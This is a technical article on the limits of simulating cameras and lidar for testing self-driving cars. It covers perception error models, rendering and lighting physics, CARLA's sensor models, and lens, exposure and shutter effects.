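# The limits of simulating cameras and lidar for self-driving cars: rendering, sensor models and runtime

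## What a driving simulator has to supply to perception software

A driving simulator is a computer program that models a road, its traffic and a car, so that driving software can operate the virtual car as it would a real one. The companies and researchers who build self-driving cars use simulators both to train this software and to test it. Some simulators compute only where every vehicle and pedestrian is, and hand the software that list. Others also compute the raw output that the car's cameras and lidar would give in the virtual scene, a task known as sensor simulation. (A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time their reflections take to return.)

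Sensor simulation is the more demanding job. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) described it as computationally heavy and "not yet sufficiently developed". *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a newer platform, AlpaSim, that uses neural networks to render photorealistic sensor data while the software drives. How accurate the data must be depends on how the driving software uses them.

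### From sensor data to steering

A camera produces a stream of images, which record colour and brightness but not distance. A lidar produces point clouds, which are sets of 3D points, usually with the strength of each reflection. Developers disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras "aren't enough". The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, by contrast, drives from camera images.

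In the traditional modular design, these data pass through a chain of programs. Perception turns them into objects, lanes and free space, and gives each object a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position, a size and often a speed. Prediction estimates where the objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control turns that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. The planner receives no pixels and relies entirely on the list that perception produced.

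Piazzoni and colleagues write this chain as a composition of functions. Let $W$ be the true set of surrounding objects, $S$ the sensors, $P$ perception and $DP$ the driving policy, meaning everything that decides how the car moves. The car's response is then

$$R = DP(P(S(W))) = DP(W + E),$$

where $E$ stands for all of perception's errors: missed objects, phantom objects, wrong positions. A simulator has $W$ for free, because it placed the objects itself. The difficulty lies in $E$.

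An end-to-end system replaces some or all of the chain with one learned network that maps sensor data to a driving path or to commands. Some of these networks keep recognisable modules. Others use no object list, so a simulator can't run them without supplying sensor data. Engineers also can't easily tell which image features these networks rely on, so it is harder to know in advance which inaccuracies in the simulated images will matter.

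### Why developers don't rely on road driving

The obvious alternative is to drive real cars until the evidence is in. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that this takes a very long time. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it does no worse. If $R$ now stands for the probability of completing one mile without a fatality, the probability of $n$ such miles in a row is $R^n$. The confidence gained is $C = 1 - R^n$, which gives

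$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

Reaching 95% confidence requires 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

A decade later, one fleet has nearly driven the smaller of those distances. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths alone, which the figure groups with serious injuries. It also weakens the usual mileage argument, since a large fleet can accumulate the miles. But Waymo had to put the cars on the streets first, and it describes these figures as retrospective validation. A developer deciding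 whether next month's software is safe to release has no such miles to count. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, also notes that a software change can require fresh evidence, and that collecting it on the road exposes people to the failures the tests are meant to find.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as the child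 began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The child reported minor injuries.

Developers can't safely test that event on a public street with a real child, but in a simulator they can run it thousands of times, varying the height of the vehicle, the angle of the sun or the speed of the child.

### One pedestrian, three uses

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, developers can use simulated sensor data of the scene in three ways, each with its own accuracy requirements.

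One use is **training**, in which a perception network learns from examples that pair sensor data with the right answer, such as a box around each pedestrian. People have to label real recordings, which is slow and uncertain work when only a pedestrian's shoulder is visible. A simulator can generate the labels itself because it stores each pedestrian's exact position. The network must respond to the simulated shoulder as it would to a real one, and the label must match that shoulder. The training set also needs variety in clothing, vehicles and weather. Individual images don't have to match a particular street, and the simulator doesn't have to model the car's braking for this use.

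In an **open-loop test**, the software processes a fixed sequence of sensor data, and its output has no effect on what comes next. For the van scene, the test can show in which frame perception first reports the pedestrian, how far off the reported position is, and whether the planner would brake. A developer with a real recording can run this test without a simulator. Simulation is useful when no recording exists, or when the developer wants the same scene at dusk. The order and timing of the partial views now matter, as does how the sensors render a narrow strip of person beside a large van. An occasional odd frame does little harm in a training set, but here it can decide the result.

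In a **closed-loop test**, the software's output moves the virtual car, and the simulator computes the next sensor data from the new position. Braking makes the pedestrian come into view more slowly, and swerving changes the angle past the van's bumper. The simulator must therefore produce accurate data from positions that nobody chose beforehand, and also model the brakes, the tyres and the software's delay correctly.

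Small timing errors can greatly increase the speed of a collision. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If the software runs at ten frames a second and detects a pedestrian one frame later, the car travels another 0.76 metres before it brakes. That leaves only about 2.85 metres for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at roughly 9.5 mph instead of 6.

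Other road users in the simulation also have to react to the car, and often they don't. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot to drive in AlpaSim, which renders scenes reconstructed from real drives. In these tests, the software ran at ten steps a second while other road users replayed their recorded movements. The car's own motion was closed loop, but a replayed pedestrian would step out at the recorded time whether or not the car had slowed down.

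Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, so it would help if open-loop scores predicted their results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for systems tested both ways. The traditional open-loop score, which measures how far the planned path lies from the one a human drove, had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving across seven systems (rank correlation −0.36, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none). A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates one plan for four seconds and scores collisions, departures from the road and progress. Its score correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight systems, though one very cautious system ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points.

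The study covered only eight systems, and its closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the game-engine simulator CARLA, so it compares two kinds of test without comparing either to driving on real roads. Still, the failure of the path-distance score has a clear cause. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, points out that open-loop tests score the software in situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations its own driving led to. Open-loop tests miss the consequences of always braking a little late. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) therefore considers closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality, and adds that safety confines it to simulation, which is hard to dispute for a case like the pedestrian behind the van.

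### Testing the planner without simulating sensors

An object-level simulator avoids much of this difficulty by skipping the sensors and passing $W$, or part of it, straight to prediction and planning. Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues (2023) note in *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* that such simulators can run faster than real time and suit work on prediction, planning and control, but can't test perception by themselves.

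The Santa Monica case shows what an object-level simulator can and cannot test. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). An object-level simulator can address much of that question, because it concerns how the planner used information it could already have had about the school, the queue and other children nearby. No object-level test can check Waymo's statement that its system detected the child immediately, because that is a claim about perception. The simulator also needs at least a geometric check on what the van hides, or the planner would receive the child's position before any sensor could have detected it.

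The perception error model lies between the two approaches. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed it as a stand-in for real sensing and perception in virtual tests. It takes the true object list and adds the kinds of mistakes that real perception makes. Piazzoni and colleagues later fitted such models to data. They ran 1,000 recorded scenes from the public nuScenes dataset through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and compared its output with the dataset's annotations. They divided the space around the car into zones and graded objects by how much of them was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected, how likely a missed one is to be picked up, and how far off the measured distance and direction tend to be.

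Apollo then drove towards a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times for each sensor set-up. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with errors fitted to camera-only perception, and in none with errors fitted to lidar or to camera, lidar and radar combined. The camera-only version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but got the pedestrian's position wrong, so a score that counted only detections would not have revealed the problem. The result comes from one version of Apollo with one front camera, and no physical test confirmed it.

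Supporters of the method reasonably argue that rendering images is unnecessary if the planner receives errors with the same distribution as the real ones. But that distribution is hard to know in rare cases. In this model the lowest visibility grade runs from 0 to 40%, so a pedestrian with one shoulder showing has the same chance of detection as one who is a third visible. The recordings were annotated only twice a second, which is coarse for an emergency that develops in tenths of a second. Where the data held no examples, the model used the average of neighbouring zones. Finer grades and more recordings would help with these problems, but the model would still describe the perception software that produced the recordings, so a new version would need a new fit.

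| Method | What the software receives | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Real sensor data | Perception, prediction | The effects of the car's own actions |
| Object-level simulation | A correct object list | Prediction, planning, control | Perception; networks that need sensor data |
| Perception error model | An object list with typical errors | How well planning copes with those errors | Errors absent from the fitted data; networks that need sensor data |
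| Sensor simulation | Simulated images and point clouds | The whole chain, including end-to-end networks | Anything that depends on sensor effects it gets wrong |

### Two ways for a simulator to mislead

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can harm a test. If simulated driving is easier than real driving, failures that would happen on the road don't show up, which creates false confidence. If it is harder, the simulator produces false alarms, or failures that no real car would have, and engineers spend their time on faults in the simulator.

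The van scene can produce either error. If the virtual lidar returns a clean cluster of points from a sleeve that a real lidar would barely detect, the perception software finds the pedestrian early and the virtual car stops when the real one might not. If the rendered pedestrian has an unnatural outline that the network fails to recognise, the virtual car hits someone the real car would have avoided. One simulator can make both errors in different scenes. They can cancel out, so that the overall pass rate matches the road even though many individual results are wrong.

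False confidence is more dangerous than false alarms. Object-level simulation with a perfect object list encourages false confidence whenever someone treats the result as a test of the whole car. False alarms can also do harm, because software tuned to avoid them may brake unnecessarily.

A visible flaw does not necessarily cause either harm. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera image with a simulated one and mark differences in the vehicles, the road markings and the general look, but they leave open whether any of these differences changes what the driving software does. Fidelity is the accuracy with which a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, and which properties matter depends on how the simulated sensor will be used. A virtual camera may be accurate enough to teach a network what half-hidden pedestrians look like but not to predict whether the car would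 have stopped in time.

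## Building and lighting the virtual scene

A simulated camera or lidar can record only what the virtual scene contains, so mistakes in the scene reach the perception software however good the sensor model is. To simulate the pedestrian behind the parked van, the scene must include the van's shape and paint, the pedestrian's clothes, the road surface, the sky and every lamp that shines on them. Artists can make all of this by hand, or a program can generate it from rules.

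### What a scene contains

The surfaces in a virtual scene are usually meshes, which are nets of small triangles. Each mesh has a material, a set of values that determines how it reflects light. These values describe its colour, its roughness, whether it behaves like metal or like plastic, and often a pattern of bumps too fine for the triangles to represent. Light sources have a position, a direction, a brightness and a colour.

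Weather affects several of these at once. In rain, light comes from a large, dim sky instead of a small, bright sun. Raindrops scatter light, and water on the road changes its reflections. People open umbrellas, and trucks throw up spray. A simulator that only draws falling streaks over a dry street misses most of these effects.

The objects then need a layout. Mütsch and colleagues point out that developers traditionally derived road maps from 3D surveys of real places or drew them by hand, and that neither method scales to the needs of virtual testing. Procedural generation instead creates layouts using rules and random choices. The simulator PGDrive, for example, joins basic road pieces into random networks. Meta-Sim2 builds street scenes from a grammar, a set of rules such as "a road has lanes" and "a lane holds cars", and learns which rules to apply.

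The stock of 3D models limits both approaches. Most game-engine simulators have a small set of mostly hand-made vehicles, people and buildings, and rearranging them never produces a van of a new shape. Generative models could enlarge the stock. GET3D, for example, produces textured 3D models after training only on 2D images.

### The rendering equation

Once the scene exists, the renderer has to work out how much light travels from each visible point to the camera. The rendering equation gives the answer for a point $x$ on a surface:

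$$L_o(x,\omega_o,\lambda) = L_e(x,\omega_o,\lambda) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o,\lambda)\, L_i(x,\omega_i,\lambda)\, \cos\theta_i \, d\omega_i$$

- $L_o$ is the light of wavelength $\lambda$ that leaves the point in direction $\omega_o$, here towards the camera.
- $L_e$ is the light that the point emits itself. It is zero for everything except lamps, screens and the like.
- $L_i$ is the light that arrives from direction $\omega_i$. The integral adds up all such directions in the hemisphere $\Omega$ above the surface.
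- $f_r$ describes the material: how strongly it redirects light from $\omega_i$ towards $\omega_o$. Chalk spreads light almost evenly, while a mirror sends it one way.
- $\cos\theta_i$ accounts for slanting light, which spreads over a larger area. The angle $\theta_i$ lies between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface.

The equation is hard to solve because the incoming light $L_i$ at one point is the outgoing light $L_o$ from whatever surface lies in that direction. The brightness of the road therefore depends on the brightness of the van, and vice versa. The equation also assumes clear air, so fog and spray need extra terms for the light lost along each line of sight and the light scattered into it from elsewhere.

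### A wet road at night

Suppose a car drives on a flat, wet road at night, with its camera 1.4 metres above the ground and its headlights at 0.7 metres. Their light reaches the road 25 metres ahead at a very shallow angle, so $\cos\theta_i$ is only about 0.028. A pedestrian standing there would receive about 36 times as much light per square metre from an equally bright part of the beam.

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters some of the light from a car's headlights back to its camera. A smooth film of water reflects about 84% of that light forwards, away from the car, so the road looks darker and the lane markings fade. The film also reflects the headlights of oncoming cars into the camera. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and an oncoming car 40 metres away has headlights at 0.7 metres, their reflection appears on the road 26.7 metres ahead. Water reflects about 72% of the light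 at that angle, compared with 2% of light from directly overhead, so a simulated material with a fixed reflectance of 2% would make the glare far too weak.

Rasterisation, the fast method that games rely on, projects each triangle onto the image and keeps the nearest surface at each pixel. A small program then computes the pixel's colour. In its basic form, it replaces the integral with a sum over a list of lamps:

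$$L_o \approx L_e + \sum_j f_r\, L_j\, V_j \cos\theta_j + A$$

Here $L_j$ is the light from lamp $j$, $V_j$ is 1 if that light reaches the point and 0 if something blocks it, and $A$ is an estimate of all indirect light. This works well for headlights on a dry road. Reflections of other objects need additional techniques. A common technique copies colours from pixels elsewhere in the same image, so a traffic light just above the frame leaves no red streak on the wet road.

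Path tracing estimates the integral itself. From each pixel it follows a line to the road, picks a new direction at random, follows that to the next surface, and continues until the path reaches a light source or the program abandons it. It then averages $N$ such paths:

$$L_o \approx L_e + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{f_r\, L_i(\omega_k)\cos\theta_k}{p(\omega_k)}$$

The probability density $p(\omega_k)$ corrects for the program picking some directions more often than others. The average approaches the exact value as $N$ grows, but the typical error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many paths.

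If the program follows too few light paths per pixel, the image is speckled. Seen from the point on the road that reflects its light, an oncoming headlight 16 centimetres across fills about one part in 56,000 of the hemisphere of possible directions. If the program chose directions uniformly and followed 100 paths per pixel, only about one pixel in 560 would include any of the lamp's light. That pixel would be far too bright, and its neighbours would have none of the lamp's light. Estimating the lamp's contribution to within about 10% would take about 5.6 million paths per pixel.

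Practical renderers avoid this by aiming paths at known lamps and along likely reflections. Light that bounces several times remains hard to sample, so *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues, 2019) traces more rays per pixel at its higher-quality settings. The problem arises in places like the gap between a parked van and the next car, where most of the light has already bounced off the road or a wall. Neural networks can remove the remaining speckle but may smear small details such as a distant reflector.

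Path tracing solves the rendering equation only for the scene as modeled. If the material values describe dry asphalt but the real road is wet, tracing more paths reduces the noise in the image without correcting the road's appearance.

### Materials for eyes, cameras and lidar

Game artists choose materials that look right to a person at a screen. The engine stores each colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, which suit the three types of colour receptor in the human eye. The rendering equation, however, holds separately at every wavelength, and colour channel $k$ of a camera adds up a whole range of them:

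$$c_k = \int S_k(\lambda)\, L(\lambda)\, d\lambda,$$

where $S_k$ is the channel's sensitivity and $L$ is the light that arrives at the pixel.

A renderer that represents light and reflectance with only three numbers, for red, green and blue, can get brightness badly wrong under artificial light. For example, a streetlamp might put all its red light into one half of the camera's red band, with strength 2 there and 0 in the other half. If a jacket reflects 90% of the light in the first half and 10% in the second, its true brightness, averaged over the band, is (2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.9. The three-number renderer multiplies the average light, 1, by the average reflectance, 0.5, and gets 0.5. The rendered jacket is therefore little more than half as bright as it should be, and following more light paths does not correct the error.

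Even in daylight, two jackets that look identical to a person can have different colours in a camera image, because the camera's colour filters don't match the eye. An odd jacket colour probably does little harm, since real jackets vary in colour. An error that affects every brake light or every lane marking is more serious, because it changes one of the network's cues in almost every scene.

Ordinary game materials lack information needed to simulate a lidar. Automotive lidars typically use infrared lasers, at wavelengths such as 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and a surface's red, green and blue values don't determine how it reflects them. Green leaves absorb most visible light but reflect near-infrared light strongly, and two equally black coats with different dyes can return very different amounts of laser light. Angle also matters. A lidar sends and receives light from almost the same position,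 so its signal depends on the part of $f_r$ that describes light going straight back to its source. Engineers design traffic signs to return light this way, while a wet road returns very little. A simulator therefore needs infrared measurements for each material, preferably at several angles.

### Appearance errors and content errors

Better lighting and materials can correct only some of a scene's faults. Mütsch and colleagues separate realism of perception (how things look to a sensor) from realism of content (which objects and surroundings exist and how varied they are). A wet road rendered without glare looks wrong to the sensor, whereas a city in which every van is clean, every lane marking is fresh and nobody pushes a pram has unrealistic content.

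A formula from Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, helps to show the difference. They define the perception gap as

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is a real-world situation, $O_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real sensor outputs in that situation, and $D$ measures how much they differ. Appearance errors raise $D$. But the formula assumes that the simulator can set up every real situation $s$, and a content error breaks that assumption. For example, a simulator that has no muddy vans can't render one at all.

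A new renderer can restore the glare on the road, but adding the mud requires new models, textures and placement rules. Content errors like the missing mud are also harder to spot, because each image may look convincing on its own and the error shows up only across thousands of them.

Details missing from a virtual scene affect training and testing differently. A training set without worn lane markings does not teach the network to handle them. In a test, missing variation limits what a pass proves about the car, because a car that stops for a pedestrian beside a clean white van may not stop beside a dark, dirty one with a ladder on its roof. Mütsch and colleagues count the small stock of hand-made objects among the causes of the reality gap.

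### CARLA

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the commercial game engine Unreal Engine, shows how progress on appearance can come at the expense of content. According to its documentation, a server renders the sensor data and computes the physics, while client programs control the vehicles and surroundings. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) reports that researchers have widely adopted the simulator for training perception networks, and adds further processing to make CARLA's data more realistic.

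The newest version of the CARLA simulator is 1.0. In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced that it had contributed to the simulator's built-in Autoware support. The larger change in rendering came in December 2024, when version 0.10.0 moved CARLA from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) describes much more detailed geometry, light that bounces between surfaces, and one rebuilt town with potholes and glass towers.

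They also list the features lost in the move. The new version lacked thirteen older towns and had only eleven vehicles, all remodelled. It was fixed to daylight, with no control over rain, fog or the sun's position, so it could not produce the wet road at night. The project has since addressed some of these gaps. CARLA's 2026 change log adds recording and replay of weather, and the current camera code includes handling for lamps at night.

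CARLA's developers kept updating the version built on the older engine. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes an update for Unreal Engine 4.26 that can restyle images from text prompts. The newer branch also has four quality levels and a ray-tracing switch for each camera. Two papers that report results "in CARLA" may therefore have used quite different images, so readers need the version and settings to compare them.

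CARLA's camera model still relies heavily on techniques from games. Its source code, *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, sets automatic exposure, a glow around bright lights, film grain and a tone curve with the parameters of photographic film. Motion blur follows a real camera more closely, because the code derives it from an exposure time of between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds. But the renderer works with three colour values instead of full spectra, and the film curve replaces the image signal processor, the chip or software that turns a real camera's raw values into a finished image.

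The lidar model leaves out much more. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp* finds where each laser ray meets a surface and computes the strength of the return as

$$I = e^{-a d},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $a$ describes absorption by the air. Neither the material nor the angle of the surface appears in the formula. With the default value of $a$, 0.004 per metre, everything at 30 metres returns a strength of 0.89, whether it is a traffic sign, a black coat or a wet road.

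The simulator then removes some points to imitate ray drop, in which a pulse hits something but the sensor registers no return. By default, CARLA discards 45% of points at random and applies a second filter to returns weaker than 0.8. Since CARLA calculates strength from distance alone, the second filter has no effect within about 56 metres. A real wet road reflects most of a laser pulse away from the car when the pulse hits it at a shallow angle, but in CARLA a wet road returns as many points as a dry one.

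The change log also lists a lidar modelled on the commercial Hesai AT128. This simulated lidar has its own scanning geometry but reuses the same strength formula. A user who needs realistic return strengths has to replace the formula and supply infrared values for the materials.

### Experiments that change only the rendering

Aljalbout and colleagues define a performance gap in addition to the reality gap: the difference between a system's scores in simulation and in reality. They argue that a system can transfer successfully without an exact copy of the world if it tolerates the remaining differences. To measure the effect of rendering, an experiment must therefore keep the objects and layouts fixed, change how the renderer draws them, and test the detector on real images.

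*On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector* (2014) came close to this design. It tuned four properties of the synthetic images to resemble real ones: blurred object edges, motion blur, random noise and material. It then switched off each property in turn, retuned the others and retrained the detector. Modelling each property correctly improved the result. Only material belongs to the scene; the other three are camera effects.

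The experiment also compared tuned settings with random ones. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with more objects found and fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Real images only | With synthetic images, random settings | With synthetic images, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM (matches object parts) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| AdaBoost (combines many simple tests) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
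| CNN (neural network) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Synthetic images with random settings barely helped, and they made one detector slightly worse. Compared with random settings, tuned settings raised the scores of the two older kinds of detector by at least 0.10, but the neural network's score by only 0.02. The 0.02 gain is more relevant because today's perception software consists of neural networks, but networks have changed so much since 2014 that even this figure is a weak guide.

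Shiny surfaces are harder to simulate because their appearance depends on everything around them. *Training Object Detectors on Synthetic Images Containing Reflecting Materials* (2019) compared three ways of making training images. Only photorealistic rendering combined with domain randomisation (randomly varying a scene's properties) showed the potential to train detectors that work reliably on real images. This suggests that reflections matter in driving scenes, where cars, windows and wet roads are all reflective, and that realism alone may not be enough.

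Comparisons between whole datasets give weaker evidence. Synscapes, a 2018 dataset of path-traced street images, also differs from game-engine datasets in its streets and vehicles. A detector that learns more from it might be benefiting from their variety rather than from the path tracing.

The same problem affects measurements of the overall gap between CARLA and real data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) trained traffic detectors on CARLA's simulated event camera, a sensor that reports brightness changes at individual pixels instead of full images. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real recordings and improved once the training set included a little real data. Going from no real training data to all real data was associated with an average gain of 0.115 in mean average precision. That figure combines errors in the scene, the rendering and the sensor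 model, so it is a poor guide to how much better lighting would help.

CARLA's ray-tracing switch now allows a cleaner experiment for driving. A researcher can replay the same wet street with ray tracing on and off, run the same perception network on both versions, and record every pedestrian that it detects in only one of them. Many such differences would show that the network is sensitive to the lighting method. If there are only a few, further work on lighting would probably help that network little, but the images could still be inaccurate, because both versions share the same materials and vehicles, including vans with no dirt on them.

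## Simulating a camera from light to finished image

A renderer works out how much light would reach each point of an image through a perfect lens. A real camera alters that light many times before a neural network receives a picture, and most driving simulators reproduce only some of the changes. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, count CARLA among the platforms that idealise their sensors. Their own simulator computes the value of a pixel as

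$$I = \Gamma\left(\min\left(\int_0^{\tau}\phi(t)\,dt,\; F\right) + n\right).$$

Here $\phi(t)$ is the rate at which light builds up charge in the pixel, $\tau$ is the exposure time, and $F$ is the full-well capacity, the most charge the pixel can hold. $n$ is the noise, and $\Gamma$ is everything that the electronics and the image signal processor (ISP) do afterwards. The lens determines which light reaches the pixel.

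### The lens

A game engine usually draws the scene as a pinhole camera would record it. In this imaginary device all light passes through one point, and a ray that arrives at angle $\theta$ from the camera's axis lands at a distance $f\tan\theta$ from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length. This stretches objects near the edge. A pedestrian 50° to the side looks 2.4 times as wide as one straight ahead who fills the same angle. Real wide-angle lenses squeeze the edges instead, so a simulator has to move each point from its pinhole distance $r$ to

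$$r_d = r\,(1 + k_1 r^2 + k_2 r^4 + \dots),$$

with constants that engineers measure by photographing a checkerboard.

A lens also passes less light to the edges of the image. *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025) models this by multiplying each pixel by $1 - G_v(1-\cos^4\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the pixel's angle from the lens axis and $G_v$ is the strength of the effect, fitted to the real camera. If $G_v$ is 1, a pixel 30° off the axis keeps 56% of its light.

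Focus needs its own formula. A point at distance $d$ from a lens focused at distance $U$ spreads into a disc whose diameter in pixels is

$$D = \frac{G_d\, f^2\,|d-U|}{N\,C\,d\,(U-f)},$$

where $N$ is the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the opening), $C$ is the width of a pixel and $G_d$ is another fitted constant, taken as 1 here. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres from a lens focused at 50 metres, with an f-number of 4 and pixels 3 micrometres wide. A 6-millimetre wide-angle lens blurs the pedestrian by a quarter of a pixel, which a simulator can ignore. A 25-millimetre long-range lens blurs the same pedestrian by about four pixels.

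A lens is less sharp towards the edge of the image even at perfect focus, but a game engine draws every part equally sharp. In *SOLAS*, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) added this blur to two computer-generated fisheye images of streets. They traced red, green and blue rays through a virtual lens made of two pieces of glass to find the point spread function, the smudge that a single point of light leaves on the sensor, for each of up to 768 zones of the image. They then blurred each zone with its own smudge. Their free software matched Zemax, a standard commercial program for lens design, with a typical error of about 0.02.

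Sharpness was then measured as the finest detail that keeps half its contrast. It did not change at the centre of the images. In the middle and outer zones, it started near 0.2 cycles per pixel and fell by 0.057 and 0.086 respectively, so the edge lost roughly two fifths of its sharpness. A pedestrian entering from the side therefore first appears in the blurriest part of the image.

SOLAS demonstrates a method but does not yet simulate a realistic camera. The virtual lens covered only 4° of view, while the images already had the distortion of a different, much wider lens. Jakab and colleagues call this combination unrealistic, and they ran no perception software on the results.

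At night the lens causes a larger problem, flare. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, note that headlamps and streetlights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them, so a tiny fraction of stray light can hide a pedestrian. Some of this light scatters off the edge of the lens opening and off dust and scratches. They describe the opening and its dirt by a function $a$ and the imperfections of the lens by a phase $\varphi$. The smudge from one point of light is then

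$$P(x,y,\lambda) = \left|\mathcal{F}\!\left[a\,e^{i\varphi}\right]\right|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. Blurring the whole scene with $P$, one wavelength at a time, puts streaks around every lamp in proportion to its brightness. A game engine instead adds a glow whose shape an artist chose. Some flare datasets paint flare onto finished images, in which a saturated headlamp no longer has its true brightness.

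The method leaves out light that bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of light at each surface, and this stray light must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so any pair of surfaces typically passes on less than one part in 10,000. A lamp 100,000 times as bright as the road could still produce a ghost image up to ten times as bright as the road.

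### Exposure, motion and flickering lamps

Chen and colleagues compute the charge in a pixel from the camera's settings. Apart from a fitted constant, the number of electrons is

$$S \propto L\,\frac{C^2}{N^2}\,\tau\,q,$$

where $L$ is the brightness of the scene and $q$ is the quantum efficiency, the share of arriving photons (particles of light) that free an electron. Pixels half as wide collect a quarter of the electrons, and a camera can make up the loss only with a wider opening or a longer exposure.

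Longer exposures blur moving objects more. If a child runs into the road at 3 metres per second, 10 metres from the 6-millimetre camera, the child's outline crosses the image at 600 pixels per second. An exposure of 16 milliseconds, about the longest possible at 60 frames a second, smears the outline over almost ten pixels, while an exposure of 0.12 milliseconds smears it over less than a tenth of a pixel.

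Jungerman and colleagues reproduce this by adding up many sharp frames from within one exposure. With too few frames, the sum shows a row of ghost copies instead of a smooth blur. Game engines usually render one sharp frame and smear each pixel along its direction of motion. That takes much less computation, but one frame doesn't contain all the background that the child covers and uncovers during the exposure.

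Automatic exposure in game engines is a more serious shortcut. In a real camera, exposure time affects brightness, motion blur and noise together. A game engine can brighten a finished frame without adding blur or noise, so a simulated night image can be bright, sharp and clean, which no real camera could produce with so little light.

Most camera sensors also read their rows one after another, so this rolling shutter records the bottom of the image later than the top. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, the running child leans by about three pixels, which probably matters little. But if a side-facing camera on a car moving at 10 metres per second (22 mph) passes a lamp post 3 metres away, the post crosses the image at about 6,700 pixels per second. A post that fills the height of the image then leans by 133 pixels. Aljalbout and colleagues list rolling-shutter distortion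 among the effects that simulators omit. Even Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), who study exposure control for driving cameras in *JOCA*, assume that all rows record at the same moment.

Row-by-row reading can also produce bright and dark bands when a lamp switches on and off too quickly for people to notice. *RIFLE* (2025), a paper on removing these bands from photographs of screens, explains that many displays control their brightness by pulsing, so rows that record during a pulse come out bright and the others come out dark. LED traffic lights and road signs can cause the same problem for a car's camera.

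Suppose an LED lamp flashes 90 times a second and stays lit for a tenth of each cycle. A daytime exposure of 1 millisecond then misses the light in about 81% of possible timings. At exactly 30 frames a second, the lamp completes three cycles between one frame and the next, so a camera whose exposures fall between flashes would record an unlit lamp in every frame. Game engines normally give a lamp constant brightness, so a simulated red light looks lit in every frame. To model flicker, a simulator needs the lamp's pulse pattern, the camera's exposure time and the moment at which each row of pixels starts its exposure.

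### Colour filters, photons and noise

A sensor's pixels respond to light of any colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Each filter blocks roughly two thirds of the arriving photons. Each pixel records only one colour, whereas a game engine calculates all three at every pixel.

Some automotive sensors replace one or more of the color filters with clear glass to collect more light. A simulator can't calculate a clear pixel's output exactly from a red, green and blue image, because the pixel adds up light from the whole spectrum.

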